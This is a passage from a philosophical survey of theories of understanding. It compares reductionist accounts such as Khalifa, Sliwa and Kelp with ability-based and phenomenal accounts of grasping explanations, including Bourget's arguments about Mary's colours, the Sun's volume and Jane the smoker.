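Strevens calls his paper only a first step, because it deals mainly with simple properties of single things. Explanations also involve relations, especially causal ones, and particular events such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He expects the account to extend to these but leaves the details for later work. On the extended account, grasping a causal structure would consist in being able to recognise it unaided.

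Of the two forecasters with the barometer, the one who relies on the correlation can recognise low pressure by the needle in normal conditions, much as people recognise dogs by their looks. To recognise that the pressure causes the storm and the needle doesn't, a forecaster has to distinguish a cause from a correlation. The obvious way is to work out what would happen if someone moved the needle, which is the what-if reasoning that Grimm describes. Unless people can recognise causes by some simpler sign, a complete recognition account would have to include that reasoning too.

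## The view that explanatory knowledge is enough

On each account so far, grasping an explanation requires something besides knowing it: a way of seeing, a set of abilities, a usable representation or a power to recognise instances. Other philosophers think knowledge is enough. In their view, someone who understands why a house burned down just knows more about why it burned down than someone who doesn't, and "grasping an explanation" means knowing a correct one well. Philosophers call this position *reductionism* because it reduces understanding to knowledge.

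### Khalifa's explanatory model

Kareem Khalifa first set out his version in 2012, in *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?* He argued that older ideas about scientific explanation could replace the accounts of Grimm, de Regt, and de Regt and Dieks without loss. He restates his alternative, the explanatory model of understanding, in *EMU Defended*, a reply to Newman. On this model, understanding why p amounts to knowing three things:

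- that q, the statement that does the explaining, is true
- that p is true
- for some link l, that l is the correct explanatory link between q and p.

The third item matters most in the case of the house. The parent knows that a bad connection overheated and set fire to the material around it. The boy knows that the wiring and the fire are linked, but he knows almost nothing about the link.

Khalifa offered the three conditions provisionally and challenged his rivals to say what they leave out. Grimm would say the ability to answer what-if questions, but Woodward introduced those questions as part of a theory of *explanation*. If a good explanation already contains information about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, someone who knows the explanation knows that too. De Regt would say skill in using a theory. Khalifa replies that if the explanation is a deductive argument,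 the skill is skill in deduction, and we can know that without a theory of understanding.

He accepts that understanding involves abilities, because he thinks all knowledge does. People know what they see through their ability to see, and what they infer through their ability to infer. He claims that the abilities involved in understanding why p are "nothing over and above" the reliable abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation of p. Scientists may tell correct explanations from incorrect ones by running experiments, or by comparing how simple the explanations are and how much they cover. These abilities can be impressive, but they are not special to understanding, since a person also needs them to know the explanation.

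### Grasping as evaluating explanations

In *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (2013), Khalifa gives a more positive account of grasping. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding why p requires a true belief that some q explains p.
2. This belief must result from the use of reliable cognitive abilities.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, these abilities include telling correct explanations from incorrect ones.
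4. So understanding requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations.

Khalifa treats the first premise as a ground rule, and his intended opponents already accept the second. He defends the third by pointing out that someone who reliably forms true beliefs about explanations can't be prone to believing false ones. If "grasping" names the central ability in understanding, grasping must involve this kind of evaluation. He claims only that evaluation is necessary, and allows that grasping may also involve some reflective awareness.

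A fire investigator, for example, evaluates several possible explanations, such as lightning, a cigarette and faulty wiring, by working out what evidence each would have left. Lightning would probably have damaged the roof, and a cigarette would have left the worst burns near a chair or bed. If she finds neither kind of damage, she rules out both causes. She is reliable if the belief she ends up with could not easily have been false.

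One might object that people who can barely evaluate explanations still have some understanding. Khalifa replies that the context determines how many rival explanations a person must be able to rule out, and that laypeople need to rule out fewer than scientists. He adds that when people can't evaluate explanations at all, their understanding is correspondingly slight.

Khalifa also compares two people at the scene of a fire where guests on their way to a costume party are dressed as firefighters. Tommy can tell the real firefighters from the guests, but not a correct explanation of the fire from an incorrect one. He would believe a real firefighter's incorrect explanation and reject a guest's correct one. Mira can't tell who is a real firefighter, but she can identify the correct explanation whoever offers it. Khalifa thinks Mira's understanding is secure and Tommy's is doubtful at best.

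This comparison makes it plausible that evaluating explanations matters more than picking out experts. It is less clear that evaluation is what the boy lacks. Suppose Grimm, instead of asking a mechanic about his Volkswagen, had replaced one part at a time. The gauges stay dead with a new fuse and a new battery, work with a new ignition switch, and go dead again when he puts the old switch back. He has evaluated the explanations by experiment and ruled out the main rivals, but he still has no idea how a bad switch could affect the gauges.

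One of Khalifa's cases suggests that the reverse is possible too. Fiona, a firefighter, collects all the evidence there is and correctly concludes that a faulty breaker box caused a fire. But a grounding wire short-circuited at the same moment, and if that had caused the fire, she would have found the same evidence. Khalifa concludes that she is not a reliable enough evaluator to have the best kind of understanding. Yet she might be as able as any electrician to trace how a breaker box sets fire to a house. Evaluation seems to determine how good a person's grounds are for accepting an explanation, and someone can have good grounds for an explanation they barely grasp.

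### Knowing more of the nexus

Khalifa's 2017 book, *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, has a better answer to the Volkswagen case, because it makes understanding a matter of degree. *Minimal understanding* is the least that counts as understanding. *Ideal understanding* is so good that no better understanding is logically possible. The context determines how close to the ideal someone must come for "understands why p" to be true of them. Khalifa's example is that he knows what the gas pedal does, which is enough for him to understand why his car moves by the standards of the road, but not by those of a repair shop.

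People get closer to the ideal by learning more of what Khalifa calls the *explanatory nexus* of p, the set of correct explanations of p and the relations between them. Other things being equal, the more completely someone grasps the nexus, the better they understand why p. Completeness depends on how many explanations and relations they grasp, how important these are, and in how much detail they grasp them.

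The relations matter because the same factors can fit together in different ways. Suppose a leaking roof corroded the wiring, which started a fire, and also ruined the smoke alarm, so that nobody noticed the fire in time. Someone who knows only that the leak, the wiring and the alarm all played a part understands less than someone who also knows that the leak caused the other two problems. The second person can see that fixing the roof years ago would have prevented both, whereas replacing the alarm would only have given people more warning.

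This also gives Khalifa a simple account of the two forecasters. He holds that a correct explanation must cite something that makes a difference to the outcome, usually in the sense that the outcome would have been different without that factor. Forcing the barometer's needle to move makes no difference to the storm, so the forecaster who relies on the needle does not know a correct explanation. Khalifa treats the answers to what-if questions as part of what people know, whereas Grimm treats the ability to answer them as part of how people grasp what they know.

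The principle about the nexus still contains the word "grasp", and Khalifa remarks that to analyse understanding in terms of grasping is to "swap out an enigma for a mystery". He therefore defines grasping part of the nexus as being in a state that resembles scientific knowledge of it, as Ylikoski (2019) explains in his review of *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*. Scientific knowledge comes from *considering* plausible alternative explanations, *comparing* them by the best available methods and evidence, and *committing* to beliefs that reflect the comparison. The more closely a person's state resembles scientific knowledge, the better they grasp the explanation.

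Ylikoski lists several measures of resemblance, including how many alternatives the person has considered and how accurate and safe from error their beliefs are. Another is the variety of ways the person can use explanatory information to achieve scientific goals, which De Regt could reasonably claim as part of his own account. Khalifa replies that knowing an explanation requires the same abilities as understanding does, so he can count those abilities without requiring anything more than knowledge.

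Ylikoski mainly complains that the book leaves readers to supply their own theory of explanation and contains little about how explanations are related. He thinks a shallow theory of explanation leads to a thin theory of understanding. This matters for the Volkswagen's owner. Khalifa can say the owner knows one explanation but not the more detailed ones, and it seems right that the owner would understand better if he knew how current reaches the gauges through the switch. But whether memorising those details would be enough depends on what it takes to know them.

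### Understanding why and knowing why

Sliwa defends the simpler view that a person understands why p if and only if they know why p. Part of her evidence is that it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why a medicine works but doesn't know why it works. Some sentences sound odd without being contradictory, such as "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining." That sentence stops sounding odd after "if", because it can be raining without my knowing it. The sentence about Jane sounds just as bad after "if", so Sliwa concludes that understanding why entails knowing why.

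She also replies to Hills's case of the pupil who happens to get the only accurate textbook. A detective might notice the decisive clue only because a spider walks over it. She was lucky to find the evidence, but once she has it, she surely knows who committed the murder. If the pupil is like the detective, the pupil knows as well as understands, so the case is not an example of understanding without knowledge.

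These arguments show only that understanding why requires knowing why. The dispute about grasp concerns whether knowing why is enough for understanding why, and many people find nothing wrong with "The boy knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why". Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, describes Sliwa's position as the view that understanding why p is having a *sufficient amount* of knowledge why p. On this view, the boy knows a little about why the house burned down, but not enough to understand why. (Palmira argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.) The amendment is plausible, but it works only if more knowledge of the same kind would be enough.

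### Whether ordinary knowledge already involves grasp

Emily Sullivan and Xingming Hu also defend reductionism, but by arguing that knowledge already requires the abilities that others reserve for understanding. Sullivan goes through Hills's six abilities one at a time. To learn any fact from others, people need to follow what they say and put it in their own words. Sullivan also thinks all knowledge requires that the knower would still have got things right if the situation had been slightly different. She thinks the ability to draw the right conclusion in similar cases reflects this requirement, though it may look more demanding. In her example, old 9-volt batteries start a fire. Someone who knows this, she argues, could also conclude that there would have been no fire if the batteries had been AA.

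Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, answers that the abilities Sullivan describes are not the ones understanding requires. Alice, for example, reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (one side is slightly more negative than the other) because they are shaped like a pyramid. She has good reasons to trust the book because her teacher recommended it and it has excellent reviews. She knows that the shape causes the polarity through her reliable ability to judge sources. But she may be unable to work out the polarity from the shape, or to say whether the bent shape of a water molecule has a similar effect.

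Alice may also be unable to say whether the ammonia molecule would still be polar if it were a flat triangle with the nitrogen atom in the centre, and her skill at choosing textbooks does not help her work this out. The nitrogen draws electrons towards itself from the three hydrogen atoms. In the pyramid, the hydrogen atoms all lie to one side of the nitrogen, so the pulls add up to an overall shift. In the flat triangle, the pulls would be at 120° to one another. Any two would each have half their strength directed against the third, so the three would cancel and the molecule would not be polar.

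Morita concludes that knowing a fact involves *using* an ability one already has, while understanding consists in *acquiring* one. This is a good reply to Sullivan, but the contrast between using and acquiring doesn't seem to be why. Morita concedes that if Alice and Bob read the same textbook with the same background knowledge, and only Bob understands, their abilities must have differed beforehand. People who learn an ordinary fact, such as where the spare key is, often acquire an ability too. What the ability allows someone to do seems more important. Alice can tell whether a book is likely to be right about molecules, but to understand their polarity she would have to be able to tell how polarity varies with shape.

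Hu's argument is harder to answer, because it concerns what-if questions about the cause itself. In 2019 he described a child who believes that her toy car is moving because she pushed it. When someone asks what would have happened if she hadn't pushed it, she is lost. Hu thinks she doesn't know that the push made the car move. He generalises as follows:

1. To know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives.
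2. So to know that Y caused X, a person must be able to rule out certain other causes.
3. Someone who can rule out another event as the cause can say that X would still have happened if that event had been different.
4. So anyone who knows that Y caused X can answer some what-if questions.

Hu infers that knowing a cause brings at least a rudimentary understanding. Morita accepts the four steps but thinks the ability comes from having the concept of a cause, not from knowing the particular cause. People can often rule out causes without knowing the real one. For example, Morita can tell that a cat sitting on a keyboard at home did not cause a car crash near the station, without any idea what did.

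That seems true, but Hu doesn't need the ability to come from the particular piece of knowledge. His conclusion follows as long as nobody can know a cause without having the ability. The argument can't show that deeper understanding comes with knowing a cause, and Hu says explicitly that he isn't claiming this. Morita imagines a student, Bob, who knows that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn counterclockwise because of the way the earth rotates. Bob can say what would happen if the earth stood still or turned the other way. But Morita thinks Bob doesn't understand why typhoons turn as they do if he doesn't realise that the effect is too weak over short distances to control which way water turns as it leaves a bathtub.

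A reductionist would say that Bob lacks a further piece of knowledge about how the effect depends on distance. Morita would say that Bob should have been able to work it out from what his teacher told him. Both describe the same gap, so to choose between the two views we need a case in which someone has all the relevant knowledge and still can't use it.

### The rote learner

Newman thinks his daughter is the beginning of such a case, since she can only recite why planes fly, while his philosophy students can apply the explanation to hang-gliders. He objects that Khalifa's third condition, knowing the correct link, begs the question if it treats the link as one more proposition to know. People must also know *how* q leads to p, which requires inferring one from the other. Khalifa must therefore either leave out the students' insight or accept that understanding needs its own theory of abilities.

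Khalifa replies that the students can explain more than the daughter can, since they know why hang-gliders fly as well as why planes do, and that this is a difference of degree. If the daughter memorised the explanation for hang-gliders too, he argues, the students would probably still know more about the link, because they know which properties of air and wings produce it. If the students also have an ability she lacks, Khalifa can count it among the abilities that knowing an explanation involves. He takes the sudden feeling of "getting it" to be the belief that one has explanatory knowledge.

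Khalifa's position is difficult to refute because he counts all inferences involving explanations as part of the theory of explanatory knowledge, so he can adopt any inferential ability a critic proposes. He says Newman's model of coupled rules could be a friendly elaboration of his own view. He and Newman would then disagree more about what to call the students' abilities than about what those abilities are.

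The second step is more substantial, because it says that what the daughter lacks is more information. Newman replies that knowing that one thing follows from another is different from inferring it. His reply leads to a regress like the one in Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise. Suppose that Newman tells his daughter more and more, and she memorises all of it:

1. She learns that planes stay up because the air pressure is greater below the wing than above it. She can't apply this to anything.
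2. She learns more about the link, namely that pressure is a force on each unit of area, so greater pressure below the wing gives a net push upwards. She can recite this, but still can't say why a hang-glider stays up.
3. She learns that a hang-glider's wing also has greater pressure below it. Now she has an answer for hang-gliders, but none for kites.
4. She learns that the same principle holds for anything with greater pressure below it than above. To use this, she has to apply it to the kite, and applying what she has learned was the difficulty from the start.

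Each addition is one more thing she needs to be able to use, like the rules for applying rules in Hills's argument about judgement.

The regress shows that nobody can make stored propositions usable just by storing more of them. It is less successful against reductionism, because it applies to all knowledge gained by inference. Someone who knows that every shop closes at six and that the bakery is a shop must still combine the two to know when the bakery closes, and another premise wouldn't do this for them. Combining them takes an ordinary ability to infer, which Khalifa already allows, and nobody concludes that it takes a special kind of grasp.

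Real rote learners usually have this ability too. Newman's daughter can presumably work out that if every child at a party gets a balloon, she will get one. She has trouble with planes because "pressure" is hardly connected to anything else she knows. If she pushed up on a tray while her father pressed down on it less hard, she might finish the reasoning herself. In that case, what she lacked was knowledge of what pressure does, and she could use it as soon as she had it.

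Newman considers a reply of this kind, that she doesn't fully know the explanation because she doesn't fully have the concept of pressure. He answers that knowing a whole explanation does not guarantee understanding it, even if having a concept involves being able to make some inferences with it. His logic students know what each line of a proof means and that it entails the next, but many still have to work hard to see why the last line is equivalent to the first. But perhaps that work consists of learning why each step is valid, when they had previously taken its validity on trust.

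So the reductionist can probably account for the rote learner, but only by requiring more of knowledge. If really knowing what pressure does includes being able to reason about it, then really knowing an explanation includes much of what Hills and de Regt mean by grasp. Understanding would then add nothing to knowledge, but mainly because the rote learner would no longer count as knowing the explanation. Whether we call what the students lack knowledge or understanding matters little to the question of whether grasp is more than reliable inference, since either way the difference between the daughter and the students lies in what they can infer.

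### Well-connected knowledge

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, offers a version of reductionism that takes the rote learner's problem more seriously. He imagines someone who knows four things about a piece of blue litmus paper that turned red:

- Applying a certain sample caused the paper to turn red.
- Acids, and only acids, turn blue litmus paper red.
- The sample is acidic.
- The paper turned red because the sample is acidic.

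This person learned each of the four facts from a different source in a different language, and has not yet translated them into one language. The person has little or no understanding of what happened. Kelp says that telling them how the facts are connected might not help, because they could learn that from another source in another language. The example uses different languages to make the isolation vivid, but any set of beliefs could be disconnected in the same way.

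Kelp's solution is to require that knowledge be *well connected*, meaning that a person's beliefs must be based on one another in a way that reflects how the facts support and explain one another. For example, the person should base their belief that the sample is acidic on their beliefs that it turned the paper red and that only acids do that. Someone has maximal understanding of a phenomenon if they know everything about it and this knowledge is as well connected as possible. The closer a person comes to this, the better they understand the phenomenon. To count as understanding it in a particular context, they must know enough to perform a task that the context determines.

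This stops the regress, because the fact that one belief rests on another is not a further proposition the person has to believe. It also requires less than Hills does. A person's beliefs can rest on one another even if the person can't draw any new conclusions, which is why Kelp can credit his passive, all-knowing agent with understanding. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether we think the agent does understand. But Kelp has changed what reductionism claims. Two people could know the same propositions and differ in how well they understand, so understanding no longer depends only on what a person knows.

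Kelp also criticises Khalifa's earlier idea, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, that a good and correct explanation is the ideal by which to judge all other understanding. In Kelp's example, a student learns a correct explanation of how objects fall, then hears Aristotle's rival explanation, on which heavier objects fall faster, and can't decide between them. Later the student learns Galileo's argument against Aristotle. If heavier objects fell faster, a light object tied to a heavy one would slow it down, but the two together would also fall faster than the heavy one alone because they weigh more, which is a contradiction. Kelp thinks the student now understands better, although the correct explanation hasn't changed. Khalifa's 2017 account seems compatible with this, because on that account considering and comparing alternatives contributes to understanding.

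### A logic of better understanding

If understanding is knowledge that comes in degrees, it should be possible to say precisely how the degrees are ordered. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, develops a formal logic for this. An earlier version of the logic distinguished two states:

- *Knowing why* p is knowing, of some t, that t explains p.
- *Understanding why* p is knowing, of some t and some u, that t explains p and that u explains why t does.

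The second state is close to what Khalifa means when he says the students know more about the link. The 2026 logic replaces the two states with a series of levels, each with a stricter standard for explanations than the one before. Level 1 is minimal understanding, which Wei equates with knowing why. Level 2 represents everyday understanding, and some higher level represents a typical scientist's. Ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every finite level, so it is the limit of the series rather than its last level. The logic can also express that one person understands why p better than another.

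Wei leaves open what makes one standard stricter than another. It could be more detail, better organisation or better answers to what-if questions, so the logic is compatible with most of the accounts of grasp. But under one of its rules, a person who has an explanation of "if p, then r" and an explanation of p automatically has a combined explanation of r. Real people have to combine the two themselves, and Newman's daughter, the rote learner, can't do that for the wing.

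## Arguments that inferential ability is neither sufficient nor necessary

Most of the accounts so far explain grasp at least partly by what people can infer. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues that this is a mistake. He treats the accounts of Grimm, Kvanvig and Wilkenfeld as versions of a single *inferential theory*. On this theory, a thought whose content is the proposition P is an occurrent grasp of P to the extent that it has suitable inferential connections to the person's other mental states. Standing grasp is a disposition to have such thoughts when appropriate.

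Bourget argues that inferential connections are neither sufficient nor necessary for grasp, that equating grasp with them makes some good explanations of behaviour circular, and that nobody can say how to measure them. He counts any causal link that resembles an inference as an inferential connection, including the link between a thought and an intention to act. For example, someone who thinks "that pan is hot" and decides not to touch it has made such a connection. He is interested in the grasp of single propositions, true or false, as well as explanations.

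### The volume of the Sun

The Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. Bourget can infer from this that the Sun's radius is more than 100,000 km, that the Sun is bigger than his house, and so on indefinitely. He thinks he reasons about the figure as well as anyone could expect, but it seems to him that he doesn't really grasp how big the Sun is. If the numeral had stood for a volume ten times as large, the same thoughts could have gone through his mind.

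A defender of the inferential theory can reply that a tenfold change in the figure for the Sun's volume should make a difference. If the Sun had ten times the volume, it would be about 2.15 times as wide and would look that much wider from Earth. Someone who connects the figure with the Sun's distance and its size in the sky can therefore tell that 10¹⁹ must be wrong. Someone who can only compare the figure with other numerals can't tell this, so the two people differ in what they can infer.

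Bourget suspects that with large numbers, people mostly grasp the numerals and the rules for using them. The equation 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, but in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, it is much less so, even to people who know both notations. He argues that if people grasped the numbers themselves, the two would be equally obvious. This is good evidence that people work with symbols. It is weaker evidence against the inferential theory, because people who find the decimal version easier can draw conclusions from it more readily. Their thoughts in the two notations have different connections to their other thoughts.

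In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget gives a similar case in which someone's grasp improves. Tara, a twelve-year-old who is good at maths, reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes this and reasons well about it, but she only fully appreciates it when she finds a scale drawing of the two. He says her inferential abilities don't seem to improve as much as her grasp does.

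Tara's inferential abilities probably do improve, though. The cube root of 1.3 million is about 109, so the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. Before she saw the drawing, Tara might have had to work this out to notice that a poster showing the Earth a tenth as wide as the Sun was wrong. Afterwards she can see the mistake at once, much as de Regt's physicists can see some consequences of a theory without calculating. Bourget could stipulate that Tara was already this quick, but then the drawing would give her only a new experience, and it would be much less clear that she had failed to grasp the proportion before.

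### Colours never seen

Colours are a harder case for the inferential theory. In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, a scientist named Mary knows all the physics and physiology of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Bourget adds that she can't imagine colours either. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, and she may be able to draw more conclusions from this than most people with normal sight. But when she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to grasp for the first time what she has long known. Knut Nordby, a real vision scientist who saw no colours at all, wrote in 1990 that his thorough theoretical knowledge could not help him understand "the true nature of colours".

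One reply is that, before her release, Mary couldn't have some of the relevant thoughts, such as thoughts about what it is like to see red, so she couldn't draw inferences from them. Bourget answers that she could borrow a word from other people. If they tell her that they use "R" for what it is like to see red, she can think that red things cause R experiences, and infer that a passing fire engine will cause one. She could have any number of such thoughts without grasping what R is.

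Another reply is that Mary gains the ability to recognise red things by looking at them. But she could already recognise them with an instrument that measures wavelengths, and Strevens requires only one method of recognising each instance. If Mary failed to grasp what red is before she saw it, his account has the same problem as the inferential theory.

It seems better to accept that Mary gains something that inference could not have given her, and to ask whether understanding-why requires it. Suppose a driver stops because the traffic light turned red. Mary, still in her room, could understand why the driver stopped, and so could Nordby. Mary could also understand why ripe tomatoes are red, since she knows which light their pigment absorbs and reflects, and could say what colour a different pigment would make them. She may not understand why red looks the way it does, but neither do most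 people who have seen red.

McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, accepts Bourget's arguments but, like Strevens, separates grasping *that* something is so from understanding why. She grasps well that she has a migraine coming on, because she knows what that is like, but she has almost no understanding of why she has one. Mary, in contrast, understands why tomatoes are red but has a poor grasp of the fact that they are.

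One of Kelp's cases is closer to understanding-why. A biology professor invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can correct small errors in the story and draw many conclusions from it, and by coincidence it is true. Kelp thinks the story still adds nothing to her understanding of how elephants evolved, and that it would be unacceptable for her to teach it.

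He is probably right, and this is a good objection to Wilkenfeld's account, which requires only a representation that the professor can put to use. But her problem is that she has no reason to believe her story. Bourget treats grasp as independent of justification, so he could agree that she grasps the story. Picturing the swimming elephants more vividly wouldn't improve her understanding.

### A shape in plain view

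Bourget argues that grasp does not require inferential ability. He thinks that someone who sees a rectangular sheet of paper can thereby grasp its shape as well as anyone could. Yet this person may not realise that two identical triangles would make the same shape, or know whether the rectangle's area is larger than that of a particular circle. If they are very weak in logic, they might not even infer that the shape is identical to itself.

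Someone could easily see the sheet as a rectangle without being able to make inferences about triangles, but it is harder to imagine someone who sees the shape and can do nothing with it. Anyone who sees the sheet as a rectangle can normally tell it from a round plate, notice a torn corner, and reach for the nearest edge. Since Bourget counts all inference-like links between mental states, at least some of these abilities should count too. Someone with none of them would have an experience of a rectangle but be unable to tell a rectangle from a circle, and it is no longer obvious that they would grasp the shape perfectly. The example is a good objection to theories that require people to know a lot about what they grasp, but a weak one to Strevens, who requires only that they recognise it.

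Seeing shapes clearly is also not enough to understand why something happens. Suppose a child tries to push a square peg 10 mm wide through a round hole 12 mm across. The peg won't go through because it measures about 14 mm from corner to corner. The child can see both shapes as well as an adult can, but if she keeps turning the peg in the hope that it will fit, she doesn't yet understand why it won't. A child who asks for a wider hole or tries to file down the corners probably does.

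### Jane the smoker

Jane has smoked for over fifteen years. A government campaign has fully informed her of the dangers, and she can describe them as well as anyone. Then a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane quits for good. Bourget thinks the natural explanation is that she grasped a danger she already knew about. She had no reason to revise her estimate of the risk, because she knew all along that some of the smokers around her would probably get cancer.

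The only links Jane lacked were between her thoughts and her intentions, so the inferential theory must count these links as part of grasp to describe her change as a change in grasp. Bourget argues that this makes the explanation circular. On this account, Jane became disposed to act on her belief because she grasped it, and grasping it consists in being disposed to act on it. Saying that Jane quit because she grasped the danger doesn't sound circular, so he concludes that grasp must be something else.

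However, the disposition that might explain Jane's quitting is much broader than that one decision. If she has started to take the danger into account generally, she will probably also see a doctor about her cough and worry about her brother's smoking. Someone who quit only because cigarettes had become too expensive would do neither. So the explanation is informative, much as "the vase broke because it was fragile" tells us that a light knock would have been enough. The explanation is shallow, because it leaves out what changed in Jane, but it isn't circular. Bourget's argument works better against someone who uses grasp to explain how Jane acquired the whole disposition.

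Or Jane may simply have been frightened. Bourget considers a similar emotional explanation of why pictures of a few people in need move charity donors more than statistics about millions. He answers that sympathy can't explain the difference, because the question is why the pictures arouse sympathy and the statistics don't. He finds it more plausible that the statistics never fully enter people's minds than that people are extremely inconsistent. He grants that an emotion could have changed Jane's behaviour directly, but stipulates that in his example it didn't. That leaves open how many real smokers are like her.

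Jane may have understood why smoking causes cancer, as doctors who smoke presumably do. Hills's six abilities do not include forming intentions, so the charge of circularity does not apply to her account. Hills needs only some other explanation of why Jane quit.

### Infinitely many consequences

Bourget also argues that it is hard to specify how much inference grasp requires. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, which is a problem for the natural proposal that someone who can infer 10% of a proposition's consequences has a 10% grasp of it. For example, "faulty wiring caused the fire" entails "either faulty wiring caused the fire or there are exactly nine whales", and the same is true for ten whales, eleven whales and so on.

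A brain is finite, so at any given time a person can draw only finitely many conclusions, and a finite number divided by infinity is undefined. If we instead take the limit as the list of conclusions gets longer, the share a person can draw approaches zero, so nobody would grasp anything. For example, someone who can draw 1,000 conclusions can draw at most 10% of the first 10,000 and 0.1% of the first million.

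Idealising leads to the opposite problem. If we measure grasp by what people could infer with perfect rationality and knowledge of all of logic, then everyone fully grasps every proposition they can think, because they could infer all its consequences. Martine Nida-Rümelin, who has an idealised account of grasping properties, avoids this by requiring that people already grasp the information they reason from. But that uses grasp to explain grasp, as she acknowledges.

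An obvious reply is that some consequences matter more than others. The following numbers are an invented illustration, not Bourget's. Rank the consequences of P by relevance, and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The weights of the whole infinite list add up to 1. Let d₁ be 1 if a person can draw the first consequence and 0 if they can't, and likewise for the others. Their grasp of P is then:

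G = d₁/2 + d₂/4 + d₃/8 + …

Someone who can draw only the first three consequences scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, while someone who could draw the infinitely many others but none of those three would score only 1/8.

For the house fire, the first three consequences might be that sound wiring would have prevented the fire, that cutting the power in time would also have prevented it, and that the same fault could start a fire elsewhere. If three obscure logical consequences came first instead, these three would rank fourth, fifth and sixth, and the same person would score 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 7/64, or about 11%. So weighting solves the mathematical problem, but the score depends almost entirely on the ranking, and the inferential theory now needs a theory of relevance to determine that ranking.

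Such a theory may not be hard to find for understanding-why. An explanation cites certain factors, and the most relevant consequences are about what would happen if those factors were different. Grimm's causal maps show which factors these are, and on Wilkenfeld's account what matters depends on the context. Bourget's challenge is more serious for a single proposition such as "ripe tomatoes are red", because it comes with no explanation to guide the ranking of its consequences.

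Other open-ended abilities are just as hard to measure. Nobody can understand more than a finite number of the infinitely many English sentences in a lifetime, but we don't conclude that nobody understands English. Bourget's own theory, that grasp is a kind of conscious experience, also had trouble accounting for degrees of grasp. In 2015 he concluded that occurrent grasp only seems to come in degrees, partly because he could not say precisely what would make one content relevantly similar to another.

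### The orrery and the all-knowing agent

Lipton's orrery shows that Earth goes round the Sun faster than Mars and regularly overtakes it. As Earth passes, Mars seems to move backwards against the stars, just like a slower car seems to against distant hills when you pass it. Lipton's learner sees this but can't put it into words. Bourget concludes that grasp doesn't require much ability to reason, because someone who could reason extensively about the orrery would be able to say something about it.

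But people can reason without words. This person might be able to turn the handle to the point where Mars is about to reverse, or show by moving the planets that Mars would never reverse if it kept pace with Earth. If they could do nothing like this, it would be doubtful that they had understood anything.

Khalifa says that such people can reliably identify the cause and lack only the ability to communicate it verbally. He also doubts that explaining requires speech. In his example, Dan knows that flipping a switch makes an object oscillate, though he may have no words for either. Fred, who is mute, knows the same thing and explains it in sign language. If Dan flips the switch to show others how it works, his gestures are a kind of improvised sign language, so it is hard to deny that he is explaining it too. The orrery is therefore a counterexample only to accounts that require people to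 put their understanding into words.

Khalifa adds that someone who *can* put the explanation into words understands more, because they know which words refer to which causes. But this seems to be extra knowledge of a language, not of the planets.

Kelp imagines a passive, all-knowing agent that he thinks also understands everything. It knows which conclusions follow from which premises but never draws any, since it already knows them all. This is compatible with ability theories, because an agent can have an ability without using it, like a fire investigator who is asleep. But Kelp then supposes that the agent *can't* draw inferences, make predictions or manipulate its representations in any other way. If it still understands everything, understanding does not require these abilities.

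The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who think understanding requires abilities can deny that an agent who knows everything must understand everything. They already doubted that knowing enough propositions could provide understanding. Kelp partly agrees, saying that the agent would seem to understand little or nothing if its knowledge were not well connected.

It is not clear that an agent could meet this condition without anything like inferential ability. If one belief is based on another, the agent holds the first because of the second, and would normally be less sure of the first if it came to doubt the second. This is an inference-like link between mental states, which is all that the inferential theory requires in Bourget's formulation. So Kelp's agent may be a counterexample to Hills and Wilkenfeld, who require people to be able to draw new conclusions, but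 it isn't clearly one to the inferential theory in general. If the agent can recall what it knows, it can also answer every what-if question, so Grimm might credit it with understanding. (A large enough lookup table could answer them too, which raises the separate question of whether it matters how the answers are produced.)

### Which accounts the arguments affect

The colour case is the most successful of these arguments, and it counts against more than the inferential theory. Mary knows that tomatoes are red and can recognise red things with an instrument, so if she doesn't grasp that tomatoes are red, neither knowledge nor recognition is enough for grasping a proposition. But Grimm, Hills and de Regt are mainly trying to explain how people grasp explanations, and Mary can grasp explanations that involve colour as well as anyone. The case of the Sun's volume may even support de Regt, since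 what Tara gains from the drawing looks like the ability he describes to see consequences without calculating.

The orrery and Kelp's agent are a bigger problem for Hills's account than for its rivals, because the most straightforward reading of Hills's list makes every ability on it necessary. Hills could accommodate the orrery by counting gestures or models as ways of explaining. To answer the case of Kelp's agent, Hills would have to either deny that the agent understands or accept well-connected beliefs in place of the ability to infer.

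McSweeney suggests in a footnote that inferential and phenomenal theorists may be talking past each other, each describing a different phenomenon. Another of Bourget's cases fits this suggestion. One kind of fact supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Sue, a philosophy student, can state this definition but can't tell whether a necessarily existing god's existence would supervene on the number of stars. After years of training, she sees that it would, because such a god exists in every possible world, so its existence never varies. Bourget accepts that Sue can now infer something she couldn't before. In this case, which involves seeing how claims fit together, grasp and inference improve at the same time. The clearest case of having one without the other involves what red looks like.

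To show that understanding-why takes more than inferential ability, Bourget would need a case in which someone can reason perfectly well with a whole explanation and still doesn't understand it. He comes closest with a student who has gone through every step of a proof many times and knows from a trusted source that it is valid, but only later suddenly sees how the conclusion follows. But a student who sees this can usually do something new, such as reconstruct a missing step or say where the proof would fail without one of its premises.

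## Whether it matters how reliable inferences are produced

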